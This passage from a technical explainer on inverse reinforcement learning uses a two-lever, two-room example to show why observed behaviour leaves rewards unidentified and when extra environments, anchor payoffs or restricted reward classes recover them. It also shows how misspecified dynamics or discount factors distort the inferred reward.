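| Reward 1: likes the lever | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Reward 2: likes room X | 1, 0 | −8, 9 | −7, 0 |
| Hates room X, loves the lever | 1, 0 | 10, −9 | 9, 0 |
| log π | −0.31, −1.31 | −0.31, −1.31 | −0.31, −1.31 |

The log π row never changes because, with log π as the reward, every state has a soft value of zero whatever the dynamics and the discount factor. A maximum causal entropy agent with this reward therefore follows the old policy in every environment with the same states and actions, not just in the lever example. This reward transfers exactly as well as the policy does, although Russell's argument for learning a reward was that it would transfer better.

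### Which differences survive which changes

Reward 2 is a shaped version of Reward 1. Potential shaping preserves optimal behaviour in any environment if the adjustment is defined on the whole transition (s,a,s′). The potential of −10 on room X then adds a reward of −9 for entering X from the lobby, by either lever, and 1 for each step inside. After the swap, lever a leads to Y and is worth 1. Lever b leads to X, which gives −9 on entry and later rewards worth 9 when discounted to the lobby, for a total of 0. Lever a is therefore better, as it is under Reward 1.

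Reward 2, however, charges for the lever and not for the entrance. Someone who pulls lever a pays 8 wherever it leads. In the original building nobody can tell the difference, because lever a never leads anywhere but X. Whenever a reward depends only on the state and the action, the shaping has to use the average potential of the next state:

R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

As Rawat and Rust point out, this average uses the old transition probabilities, so rewards that predicted the same behaviour before can predict different behaviour under new ones. The error at each step is

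γ(E_old[Φ(s′)] − E_new[Φ(s′)])

For lever a, this is 0.9 × (−10 − 0) = −9, and for lever b it is 0.9 × (0 + 10) = 9. Adding these errors to the Reward 1 values of 1 and 0 gives the −8 and 9 found above.

Even shaping on transitions fails when the discount factor changes from γ to γ′. The shaping still adds γΦ(s′) at each step, but only γ′Φ(s′) cancels, which leaves (γ − γ′)Φ(s′). For room X, the remainder is 0.4 × (−10) = −4 per step, or a discounted total of −8 from the lobby with γ′ = 0.5. Lever a is therefore worth 1 − 8 = −7.

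S′-redistribution, by contrast, keeps each action's average reward the same, so a new discount factor makes no difference, but new dynamics change the average. Pulling the faulty lever, which led to X 80 per cent of the time and otherwise to Y, had an average reward of 1 under three reward functions: 1 for the pull, 1.25 for reaching X, or 5 for reaching Y. If someone repairs the lever so that it always leads to X, the averages become 1, 1.25 and 0.

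In the table below, a difference between two rewards survives a change if the rewards are certain to still rank all policies the same way. The rewards in the last row may not have ranked all policies the same way even before the change, so there the difference survives if they still have the same best policies.

| Difference between the rewards | New starting state | New dynamics | New discount factor |
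|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping on transitions (s,a,s′) | Survives | Survives | Fails |
| Shaping folded into a reward on (s,a) | Survives | Fails | Fails |
| S′-redistribution | Survives | Fails | Survives |
| Multiplication by a positive number | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| The same constant added to every step, in a task that never ends | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Larger penalties for actions that an optimal demonstrator never takes | Survives | Fails | Fails |

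The first column assumes that the observer knows what the demonstrator would do in every state, including those that an optimal demonstrator never visits.

### Why nobody can guarantee transfer

The three standard behavioural models leave both shaping and S′-redistribution undetermined, so a learned reward can fail when either the dynamics or the discount factor changes. Skalse and Abate proved that, under any of these models, the learned reward is not guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true one if the dynamics differ at all. The same is true if the discount factor differs, unless the choice of action never affects what happens next. These results hold even if the observer has unlimited data and an exactly correct behavioural model.

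Even a small change in the dynamics can make the choice of matching reward matter greatly. In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate measured the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank policies identically, to 1, the largest distance possible. They proved that however small the change in the dynamics, the set of matching rewards contains pairs whose distance in the new environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. They proved the same for changes in the discount factor.

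In the faulty lever example, suppose one reward gives −249 if the lever leads to X and 1,001 if it leads to Y, while another gives 251 for X and −999 for Y. Both average 1 when the lever leads to X 80 per cent of the time. If that probability rises to 81 per cent, the first average falls to −11.5 and the second rises to 13.5. Lever b is still worth 0 under both rewards, so it is now the better choice under the first, while the faulty lever remains better under the second.

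The example depends on enormous rewards that nearly cancel, and few people would have such preferences about a lever. If every reward had to lie between −10 and 10, the same change could move the average by at most 0.2. The theorem therefore shows that a learned reward isn't guaranteed to work in a slightly different environment, but it doesn't show that the reward will usually fail there. The limit on the size of rewards would have to come from outside the original behaviour, as would the restrictions that adversarial IRL uses to learn a portable reward or the extra data from watching the demonstrator in several environments.

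### Predictions that every matching reward shares

Economists have asked which predictions are the same for every matching reward. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, call such a prediction identified, even when the reward is not. For almost any change to the decision problem, they worked out the exact conditions under which a prediction is identified.

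Every matching reward gives the same prediction about the effect of a fixed bonus, so the observer can make that prediction without knowing why the demonstrator preferred lever a. Suppose someone offers a bonus of 2 for pulling lever b. Under every reward in the lever table, b was worth 1 less than a and is now worth 1 more, so the demonstrator pulls b 73 per cent of the time.

Predictions about removing an option are also the same whichever matching reward is chosen. Suppose a noisy demonstrator pulls three levers 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time, and no further choices follow. Without the first lever, they will pull the other two 75 and 25 per cent of the time. When later choices matter too, the calculation is longer, but shaping still cancels. Van der Laan and colleagues give the examples of taking an option off a platform and restricting a menu of treatments. The observer can use log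 π as the reward to predict both the new behaviour and how much the agent gains or loses. They warn that this generally fails if the dynamics or the discount factor also change.

The effect of a percentage change, by contrast, is usually not identified. Suppose someone halves the reward for pulling lever a. Under Reward 1 it falls to 0.5, and the demonstrator pulls the lever 62 per cent of the time instead of 73. Under Reward 2 it goes from −8 to −4, so pulling the lever is worth 5 in total and the figure rises to over 99 per cent. For a demonstrator who hates room X but loves the lever, the figure falls to 2 per cent.

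Subsidies for firms raise the same problem. A firm pays an entry cost to enter a market and may recover some scrap value when it leaves. Data on either are rare, so economists often set the scrap value to zero. Entry then looks less attractive than it is, so the estimated entry cost has to be low, or even negative, to explain why firms enter. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that such a model can predict the wrong direction for the effect of a percentage subsidy. For example, if the estimated cost is negative, cutting it by a fifth moves it closer to zero, which makes entry less attractive in the model.

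Kalouptsidi and colleagues found a similar contrast in data on American farmland, whose owners decide whether to plant crops. An earlier model had assumed that some costs of switching between land uses were zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used resale prices to measure what a field is worth to its owner, which is the value of a state and cannot be determined from behaviour alone. The prices were inconsistent with the assumption of zero costs. The earlier model and the version using resale prices predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, but they predicted responses in opposite directions to a rise in the cost of replanting, which is similar to a fertiliser tax.

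Observed behaviour generally doesn't identify predictions under new dynamics either, or predictions of what one group would do with another group's payoffs. Questions about welfare are harder still, because correctly predicting what people will do is necessary but not sufficient for knowing how well off they will be. Suppose someone moves the demonstrator from the lobby straight into room X. Every matching reward predicts that the demonstrator will wait there, since they can do nothing else. But being in room X is worth 0 under Reward 1, 10 under Reward 2 and −10 to someone who hates the room, so the observer can't tell whether the move made the demonstrator better off.

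When the data don't identify a prediction, it may still be possible to bound it. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) calculates the highest and lowest outcomes across all the matching rewards that satisfy some mild conditions, such as positive entry costs. It applies this method to a 2007 study by Das, Roberts and Tybout, which compared three export subsidies and found that subsidising revenue gave the best net return and subsidising the cost of starting to export gave the worst. That ranking holds under weaker assumptions than the study made, but only if scrap values are the same in every state. Without that condition, subsidies for starting to export could be the best of the three.

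## What extra evidence or assumptions can single out one reward?

Most IRL algorithms return a single reward function, so they have to choose among the rewards that fit the observed behaviour. Some apply a fixed rule that needs no further data. Others need more observations, or an assumption about the reward that rules out most of the candidates.

### Rules for choosing

Ng and Russell proposed a rule when they formalised the problem in 2000. As Amin and Singh write it out, the observer looks for the reward that maximises

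Σ_s [ value of where the demonstrator's action leads − value of where the next-best action leads ] − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

while keeping every state's reward within fixed limits. The first sum favours rewards that make the demonstrator's choices clearly right, not just narrowly right. The second, with weight λ, favours rewards that are zero in most states.

In the two-lever example, suppose the demonstrator always pulls lever a and every reward lies between −1 and 1. The first sum is then 10 × (R(X) − R(Y)). For any λ below 10, the rule gives room X a reward of 1, room Y a reward of −1 and the lobby 0. For any λ above 10, it gives everything 0. The observer would conclude either that the demonstrator dislikes Y exactly as much as they like X, or that they have no preferences, depending on λ, which has nothing to do with the demonstrator.

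Amin and Singh tested the rule on simulated agents in 100 ten-by-ten mazes, where one square had a reward of 10, five had 1 and the rest had none. They tried ten values of λ, and even with the best combination of maze and λ, the estimated reward for at least one square was off by more than 5.

Another possible rule is to pick the smallest reward that fits. If a noisy demonstrator pulls lever a 73 per cent of the time, the matching rewards are those for which

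(r_a − r_b) + 9(x − y) = 1

where r_a and r_b are the rewards for pulling the levers, and x and y are the rewards for a step in each room. The solution with the smallest sum of squares gives the levers about 0.006 and −0.006 and the rooms about 0.055 and −0.055. The rooms get most of the reward because a payment that recurs forever can be small and still explain the choice. An observer who instead wants as few non-zero rewards as possible faces a four-way tie. The demonstrator may like lever a, dislike lever b, like room X or dislike room Y.

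*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* uses a least-squares rule to pick one reward from those that fit the same behaviour. The paper presents this reward as a canonical representative of the set and does not present the rule as a way to remove the ambiguity.

A Bayesian observer starts with a prior, a probability for each reward function before seeing any behaviour, and multiplies it by the probability of the observed behaviour under that reward. Rewards that predict the same behaviour get the same multiplier. If the prior makes Reward 2 (for being in room X) ten times as likely as Reward 1 (for pulling the lever), Reward 2 is still ten times as likely after a million pulls. This prior may well be sensible, since few people value pulling a lever for its own sake, but that knowledge doesn't come from the demonstrations.

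Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list margin rules, Bayesian methods and several other ways to single out a reward, and note that none guarantees finding the true one.

### Keeping the whole set

The observer can also decline to choose a single reward. In 2021, Metelli and colleagues treated the output of IRL as the set of all rewards under which the demonstrator is optimal, which they call the feasible set. Later work has established how much data an algorithm needs to estimate this set.

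A machine that has to act still needs a way to choose when many rewards match the behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, look for a choice that is robust to this ambiguity. One robust approach is to choose the action with the best worst case. Suppose a builder has swapped the two rooms and the machine considers only three rewards: Reward 1, Reward 2 and the one for a demonstrator who hates room X but loves the lever. Lever a is worth at least −8 under all three and lever b at least −9, so the machine pulls lever a, though this is a weak reason to prefer it. If it could walk away for a certain 0, it would. If it considered every matching reward, neither lever would have a worst case, because the rewards can be arbitrarily large. Preparing for the worst case therefore works better after other evidence or assumptions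 have narrowed the set of rewards.

### A second environment

Watching the same demonstrator before and after the swap does exactly that. Let G₁ be the gap in value between lever a and lever b in the original building, and G₂ the gap after the swap. The observer can calculate both from how often the demonstrator pulls each lever:

G₁ = (r_a − r_b) + 9(x − y)

G₂ = (r_a − r_b) − 9(x − y)

Adding the equations gives r_a − r_b = (G₁ + G₂)/2, and subtracting them gives x − y = (G₁ − G₂)/18.

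| Reward | G₁ | G₂ | Lever a minus lever b | Room X minus room Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1: likes the lever | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward 2: likes room X | 1 | −17 | −8 | 1 |
| Hates room X, loves the lever | 1 | 19 | 10 | −1 |

Three rewards that were impossible to tell apart now lead to three different behaviours. The observer still doesn't know how the levers compare with the rooms, because in both buildings the demonstrator must pull one lever and then enter one room. A third building in which lever b leads back to the lobby would settle this, since the demonstrator could then choose between entering a room and spending more time on the levers. The only remaining unknown would be a constant added to the reward at every step, which can't be inferred from behaviour in a task that never ends.

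Cao and colleagues proved in general that a maximum causal entropy demonstrator's behaviour in two environments determines the reward up to a constant if the environments' dynamics or discount factors differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the exception in terms of potential shaping. Two environments are not enough if shaping the reward with one potential in the first and another in the second can produce the same new reward.

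Rolland and colleagues turned this into a condition that a computer can check. Each environment has its own unknown value function, so with n states there are 2n unknown numbers. The reward is the same in both environments, which gives one equation for each state and action. The observer can determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

rank [ I − γ₁P¹_a , I − γ₂P²_a ] = 2n − 1

where the matrix has one block of rows for each action a, and P¹_a and P²_a are the transition tables of the two environments. The rank is the number of equations that are not just combinations of the others. The three-state lever problem needs a rank of 5, but the swap gives only 4, which is why the comparison between levers and rooms stayed open. Larger problems often do better. Rolland and colleagues generated random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and all 100 pairs met the condition.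 In a ten-by-ten grid, it was enough to change how often the agent's moves went astray from 40 per cent to 20 per cent.

A patient and an impatient demonstrator in the same building can also reveal r_a − r_b and x − y, because the difference between the rooms counts nine times in the value gap for the patient demonstrator but only once for an impatient one with γ = 0.5. The observer needs to know both discount factors, and the two demonstrators must have the same rewards.

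Some parts of the reward can't be identified, however many demonstrators there are. Nobody's actions affect the weather, so a driver's love of sunshine adds the same amount to the value of every route. Rolland and colleagues proved that the reward is never fully identifiable when the state includes a variable that, like the weather in this example, changes independently of everything else.

A machine can often act well without knowing the full reward. Rolland and colleagues also worked out exactly when every reward that fits two environments gives the right policy in a third. In a grid with random winds, four demonstrators facing different wind patterns were enough to predict behaviour under any other pattern. In a model of a firm's investment, the rank was 552, below the 799 needed for full identification, but the learned reward still gave the right policy in a much more volatile market.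 How much the firm dislikes the volatility remains unknown, which matters for assessing welfare but not for predicting investment.

### How different is different enough?

The rank condition assumes that the observer knows each policy exactly. When the observer has only a finite record of behaviour, a second environment can meet the condition and still barely help to identify the reward.

Suppose the second building has the original layout, but each lever leads to the wrong room 1 per cent of the time. Someone with Reward 1 still pulls lever a 73 per cent of the time, and someone with Reward 2 pulls it 69 per cent of the time. A hundred pulls would not reliably tell the two rewards apart. The difference between the two value gaps is 0.18(x − y), so if the observer's estimate of that difference is off by 0.1, the estimate of x − y is off by 0.56. With a full swap, the same error would change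 the estimate of x − y by less than 0.006.

After a full swap, someone with Reward 2 pulls lever b practically every time, so 1,000 pulls show only that G₂ is below about −5.8. The observer can be fairly sure that the demonstrator prefers X to Y by at least 0.38 per step, but can't tell that the true figure is 1.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example where the learned reward is the exact opposite of the true one. The demonstrator gets a reward of 1 in one state and 0 in the only other state. In the first environment, actions don't affect the next state, and in the second, one action has a tiny effect. The demonstrator therefore acts almost at random in both, and so would someone with the opposite preference. The two environments together meet the rank condition, but in a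 new environment where actions matter more, a machine with the reversed reward tends to leave the state that the demonstrator wants to be in.

They replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle. In each environment, the changes to the reward that leave behaviour the same form a flat surface in the space of all rewards. If the surfaces for two environments are almost parallel, a small error in fitting the behaviour allows a large error in the reward. Leaving aside the constant, which lies in both surfaces, let θ be the smallest remaining angle between them. The guaranteed limit on the loss in a new environment is then proportional to

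(error in fitting the demonstrators) / sin²(θ/2)

so halving a small angle makes the limit four times as large.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that a reward learned from one demonstrator works approximately in environments close enough to the original. They limit the size of the rewards, so their result is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem that even a tiny change to the environment can make rewards that fit the same behaviour disagree completely.

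The guarantees are very loose, however. For a maximum causal entropy demonstrator, the bound on the loss includes the factor exp(2R/((1 − γ)α)), where R is the largest possible reward. With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and α = 1, that factor is about 485 million, so nobody could use the formula to certify a reward learned from a realistic amount of data. This is a worst-case bound, though, and in the paper's simulations the learned reward improved as the angle grew, as the theory predicts.

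### Choosing the environments

The observer would like to choose the environments that reveal more about the reward. Amin and Singh showed how quickly this can work when the observer can build any environment, the demonstrator is optimal and rewards depend only on the state. The observer first finds the best state through a knockout tournament. In each round, the observer pairs the remaining states, and the demonstrator can stay in one state of a pair or move to the other. Half the candidates drop out each round. A similar tournament finds the worst state.

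In each remaining state, the observer then offers a choice between staying there for certain and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability p and to the best with probability 1 − p. If the demonstrator is indifferent at p = 0.3, that state's reward is 70 per cent of the way from the worst to the best. Each answer halves the range of possible values of p, and the observer can test all the states at once. With 1,000 states and an accuracy of one part in 1,000, the whole procedure takes about 30 experiments. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

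Amin and Singh call such control over the environment unrealistic. When the observer has only a fixed list of environments, they suggest choosing, at each step, the one guaranteed to eliminate the most candidate rewards. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) also let the learner choose the demonstrator's next environment, reasoning that a human expert's time is the main expense.

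In November 2026, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues added guarantees for finite data in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm first goes through all the available environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal most about what is still uncertain. After the first phase, the largest loss in any available environment falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, however many environments there are. A new environment may bring a further loss that more demonstrations cannot reduce, because it comes from parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal.

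They tested the method with simulated demonstrators in 100 random mazes. A version without the first phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in rotation did after 100. This version performed best, but the guarantee does not cover it. The algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A demonstrator who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that they have no preference among the squares they can reach.

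Other recent guarantees apply to a single environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in their 2026 paper that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights falls as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so four times as much data halves the error. They measure the error by its effect on behaviour, which leaves out any error that doesn't affect behaviour in that environment. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* likewise bounds the error in estimating its canonical reward, which may differ from the demonstrator's.

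### Knowing one payoff

Economists usually assume instead that they already know the reward for one action in each state, often called the anchor action. The idea goes back to Hotz and Miller in 1993, and Magnac and Thesmar gave the standard theorem in 2002. In John Rust's study of bus maintenance, the anchor action is replacing the engine, because the price of a new engine is on record. *Deep PQR* (2020) points out that a firm typically earns nothing from a market it doesn't enter or a product it doesn't sell.

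If the known action a₀ has a reward of zero and the temperature is 1, the maximum causal entropy model gives

V(s) = −log π(a₀|s) + γE[V(s′) | s, a₀]

This equation has the same form as the Bellman equation for someone who always takes action a₀, so it has exactly one solution. In a state where the demonstrator rarely takes a₀, the zero-reward action, the other actions must be good, so the state has a high value. Once the observer knows V, the formula for matching rewards, r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)], gives the rewards for all the other actions.

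In the lever example, suppose the observer assumes a reward of zero for pulling lever b and for waiting in either room. Both rooms then have a value of 0, and the lobby has a value of −log 0.27 = 1.31. The reward for lever a is therefore −0.31 + 1.31 = 1, so the observer recovers Reward 1.

If the demonstrator has Reward 2, only one of the three assumptions is wrong, since waiting in room X is worth 1, not 0. But the estimated reward for lever a is then 1 instead of −8, so a machine using this estimate would pull the wrong lever after the swap. The estimate for lever a is 1 − 9x, where x is the assumed reward for room X, so any error in x causes an error nine times as large in the estimate.

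*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the assumption as a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. This is true in the sense that the assumption never makes the model fit the behaviour any worse. Similarly, *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL and Dynamic Discrete Choice Model* (2025) notes that an arbitrary choice is fine for someone who only wants a reward compatible with the observed policy. But "waiting in room X is worth nothing" is a claim about the demonstrator that may be false, and the data can't reveal the error because a false claim fits them just as well.

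### Narrower classes of reward

The observer can also assume that the reward depends on only a few things. In the investment model, Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three quantities from a firm's accounts: sales, remaining capital and new investment. Two demonstrators were then enough to determine the weights exactly, with no unknown constant added to the reward.

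A more common assumption is that the reward depends on the state but not the action. In the lever example, this forces r_a = r_b, so the rooms must account for the whole gap and x − y = 1/9. The observer would report that the demonstrator likes room X. If the demonstrator has Reward 1 and just enjoys pulling lever a, that report is wrong, but the observer would find out only if someone swapped the rooms.

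Even when rewards depend only on the state, the layout of the environment affects whether behaviour can identify them. For example, if a piece on a chessboard must move one square up, down, left or right at each step, every move changes the colour of its square. A bonus for standing on black squares would therefore add the same total to every path from a given starting square, so we couldn't tell from the piece's moves whether the bonus exists. If the piece could also stay where it is, this problem would disappear, because it could spend more time on black squares.

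Kim and colleagues published conditions of this sort in 2021 for deterministic tasks with a deadline, and Cao and colleagues extended them to random outcomes. In these results, the reward can depend on the action but cannot change over time. One sufficient condition is that the demonstrator can stay in the starting state, can reach every other state from there, and has at least one more step than it needs to reach the farthest state.

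The deadline helps because it changes how much the future matters. If the building closes right after the demonstrator pulls a lever, the choice depends only on the levers. If it closes one step later, the rooms count too, with a weight of 0.9. Someone with Reward 2 would avoid lever a in both cases, although they prefer it when they can stay in room X forever. Comparing the two cases separates the reward for levers from the reward for rooms, as the swap does.

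### Adversarial IRL

The best-known algorithm based on state-only rewards is adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), from Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A classifier learns to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from the machine's, while the machine learns to behave so that the classifier can't. The classifier estimates the probability that a step came from the demonstrator as

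D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

where π is the machine's current policy and f is a learned function. When the machine imitates the demonstrator perfectly, the classifier can only guess, so D = 1/2 and f = log π. With no restriction on f, the algorithm therefore ends up with the reward that merely restates the policy.

To avoid this, Fu and colleagues split f into a reward and a shaping term:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

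Since g depends only on the state, it can't account for all of log π, and h has to account for the rest. They proved that g equals the true reward and h equals the true value function, each plus a constant, if the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, and the environment links all the states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. The chessboard fails this last condition because the next square always has the opposite colour. The lever building fails it because no state leads to the lobby. Cao and colleagues later pointed out that the linking condition is not enough by itself. If there is only one action, for instance, all the states may be linked, but the demonstrator never makes a choice, so its behaviour gives no information about the reward.

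In one experiment, Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run and used its movements as demonstrations. They then shrank and disabled its two front legs. With a copy of the original policy, the damaged ant failed to move forward and scored −58.8. An ant trained on the state-only AIRL reward learned to turn round and crawl with its hind legs, scoring 130.3. An ant trained directly on the true reward scored 315.5, so the learned reward led to about 41 per cent of that score.

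The restriction also lowered performance on a simulated running task called Half-Cheetah, where nothing changed between training and testing. State-only AIRL scored 891.9, compared with 1,839.8 for AIRL without the restriction.

These results are from 2017, and later researchers had mixed success with the method. *f-IRL* (2020) repeated the ant test with the original environment code but couldn't match AIRL's published performance. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the problem to the reinforcement learning algorithm used during training, not to the reward-plus-shaping form, and gets better transfer by using one algorithm to learn the reward and another to train on it in the new environment. The theorem assumes that training succeeds perfectly, which is hard to achieve with neural networks.

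### When the demonstrator is a person

Known payoffs are hard to find in a person's ordinary life. Suppose a reader can stop reading a serial novel after any chapter. Stopping at midnight means going to sleep and stopping at noon means going back to work, and the reader doesn't value these equally. An observer who gives stopping a reward of zero in both cases, because the story then gives the reader nothing more, will explain the difference in behaviour by inventing a taste for particular chapters. Known payoffs are easier to find for firms, because their accounts at least record what they earn when they do nothing.

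State-only rewards also fit people poorly, because people care about how they get things. Someone who wins a chess game by cheating may end up in the same state as someone who wins fairly, but feel differently about it. One could add the history of the game to the state, but then the observer needs to see that history, and every new distinction adds another unknown reward.

Letting the observer choose the environments works for small decisions. A psychologist can change the payoffs in a game, and a shop can rearrange its shelves, but nobody can reassign people's careers or marriages to see what they do next, and few volunteers would tolerate many unsolvable mazes. Comparing different people requires no experiments, but it assumes that they all want the same thing, which is often what the observer is trying to find out.

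The most promising evidence comes from changes that happen anyway. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one demonstrator whose environment varies over time. For example, if an injured runner can stay just as fit by swimming, the observer can see whether they swim eagerly or wait impatiently to run again. This is a natural version of swapping the rooms. It works only if the runner's tastes stay the same, they know that swimming would keep them fit, and the observer knows that they know. Measuring a preference with any accuracy also takes many choices before and after the change. People choose a route to work hundreds of times a year, so a closed road can reveal a good deal about what they like in a route, but a similar change reveals much less about what they like in a career, because they choose one only a few times in their lives.

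## What happens when the assumed environment is wrong?

Every method so far has relied on the observer knowing how the environment works and how much the demonstrator discounts the future. Even if both stay fixed, an observer who is slightly wrong about one of them can infer a reward that reverses a preference, though sometimes the error in the reward is also small.

### A lever that slips

In a stronger version of Reward 2, pulling lever a gives a reward of −89 and each step in room X gives 10. Staying in the room forever is worth 100, or 90 when valued from the lobby, so Q(a) = −89 + 90 = 1 and Q(b) = 0. If both levers always work, people with this reward pull lever a 73 per cent of the time, as often as people with Reward 1.

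Now suppose that lever a actually leads to room Y 2 per cent of the time. The demonstrator knows this and the observer doesn't. Then

Q(a) = −89 + 0.98 × 90 = −0.8

and the demonstrator pulls lever a only 31 per cent of the time. The observer, who thinks that the levers never slip, concludes that the demonstrator prefers b when the levers never slip. In fact this demonstrator would then prefer a.

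A wrong discount factor can do more damage. If the observer assumes 0.9 and the true value is 0.89, room X is worth only 80.9 from the lobby. Q(a) is then about −8.1, so the demonstrator pulls lever a about once in 3,300 tries. The observer sees an overwhelming preference for b, although a would be the better lever under the same reward with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Reward | Q(a) as the observer assumes | Q(a) if lever a slips 2% of the time | Q(a) if γ = 0.89 |
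|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1: 1 for pulling a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward 2: −8 for pulling a, 1 per step in X | 1 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Stronger Reward 2: −89 for pulling a, 10 per step in X | 1 | −0.8 | −8.1 |

The last row goes wrong because the preference for lever a is a small difference between two large numbers. A 2 per cent error in 90 is 1.8, which is more than the difference of 1.

People make real choices with this structure. A medical student gives up years of sleep and income for a career that may last for decades. An observer who slightly misjudges the drop-out rate, or the student's patience, could easily be wrong about whether the benefits outweigh the sacrifice. Patience matters more the further ahead people look. For example, lowering the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.98 halves the value of a payment that recurs forever.

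As with the gated road in Nottingham, the mistake does no harm until someone corrects the observer's description of the environment. Suppose the observer explained the 31 per cent by a reward of 89.2 for pulling lever a and a reward of −10 for each step in room X. This fits if the levers work perfectly, because pulling lever a then has a total value of 89.2 − 90 = −0.8. Once the observer learns about the slipping, the total becomes 89.2 − 88.2 = 1, and the machine pulls the lever that the demonstrator avoids.

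### Measuring how wrong a reward is

Working out how bad such errors can get in general requires a measure of the distance between two rewards. Subtracting one reward's numbers from the other's doesn't work, because doubling a reward changes its numbers without changing any preferences. Also, rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for lever a are almost equal as numbers but make opposite levers the better choice.

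Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a distance called STARC, short for standardised reward comparison. The calculation has three steps:

1. Replace each reward with the smallest one (by sum of squares) that potential shaping and S′-redistribution can turn it into.
2. Divide the result by its own length, so that the scale no longer matters. (If the result is zero, leave it alone.)
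3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

Two rewards are at distance 0 if they rank all policies the same way and at distance 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. The lever building involves only one choice, so the distance there can take only three values. It is 0 if both rewards favour the same lever, 1 if they favour different ones, and 0.5 if one favours a lever and the other is indifferent. In larger environments, the distance can take any value from 0 to 1.

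The distance between the learned and true rewards also limits the harm from relying on the learned one. If a machine switches to a policy that is at least as good by the learned reward, its loss by the true reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. The worst such loss is also at least some positive constant times the distance, so a small distance is both sufficient and necessary for safety in this sense.

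### Arbitrarily small errors

Skalse and Abate's first theorem on wrong parameters covers every behavioural model in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, including the three standard ones. If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the true one, there is no guaranteed bound below 0.5 on the distance between the inferred and true rewards, unless actions never affect the next state. The second theorem shows that any error in the assumed dynamics, even a small one in a single transition probability, also rules out such a guarantee. It covers every model in which S′-redistribution leaves behaviour unchanged.

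The figure of 0.5 comes from comparing two people who have different rewards but behave the same way. In the building where lever a slips, both pull it 31 per cent of the time. One has the stronger Reward 2, and the other simply dislikes lever a by 0.8. With perfect levers the first would prefer a and the second b, so by that standard their rewards are 1 apart. The observer sees the same behaviour from both and so returns the same answer, which must be at least 0.5 from one of the two rewards.

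If we judge the rewards in the real, slipping building, the two people agree, but the rewards that fit the observer's wrong description no longer agree, as the reward that strongly penalises room X showed. The demonstrator's environment differs from the observer's, so any environment we use for comparison must differ from at least one of them, and one of these problems always arises.

Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly orthogonal, or unrelated, rewards. By their formula, however, orthogonal rewards are about 0.71 apart, and 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. An observer who ignored the data and always reported that the demonstrator was indifferent to everything would be exactly 0.5 from the truth, or 0 if the demonstrator really was indifferent. So with even a slightly wrong discount factor, IRL has no better worst-case guarantee than this observer.

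If the observer instead assumes the wrong temperature, the inferred reward is off by a constant factor, but it still ranks policies correctly. Skalse and Abate therefore count the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models as fully robust to this mistake. Unfortunately, the discount factor is hard to estimate. Skalse and Abate cite studies of how people discount the future, and the estimates vary widely.

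### Ruling out the troublesome rewards

These theorems are about the worst case over all possible rewards, so one bad pair breaks the guarantee even if the inference works well for nearly all the others. When the error is tiny, the bad pair again needs very large reward values that almost cancel. For instance, if lever a slips once in 10,000 pulls, Reward 2 must be more than 1,100 times stronger before the slipping reverses the preference.

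A larger error in the assumed environment can cause problems even with ordinary rewards. Skalse and Abate give the example of a machine on a grid with a slippery floor, where a step to the right takes it straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for each of these outcomes. Another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. Steps to the left have the same rewards with the signs reversed. On the slippery floor, nobody can tell the two rewards apart. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

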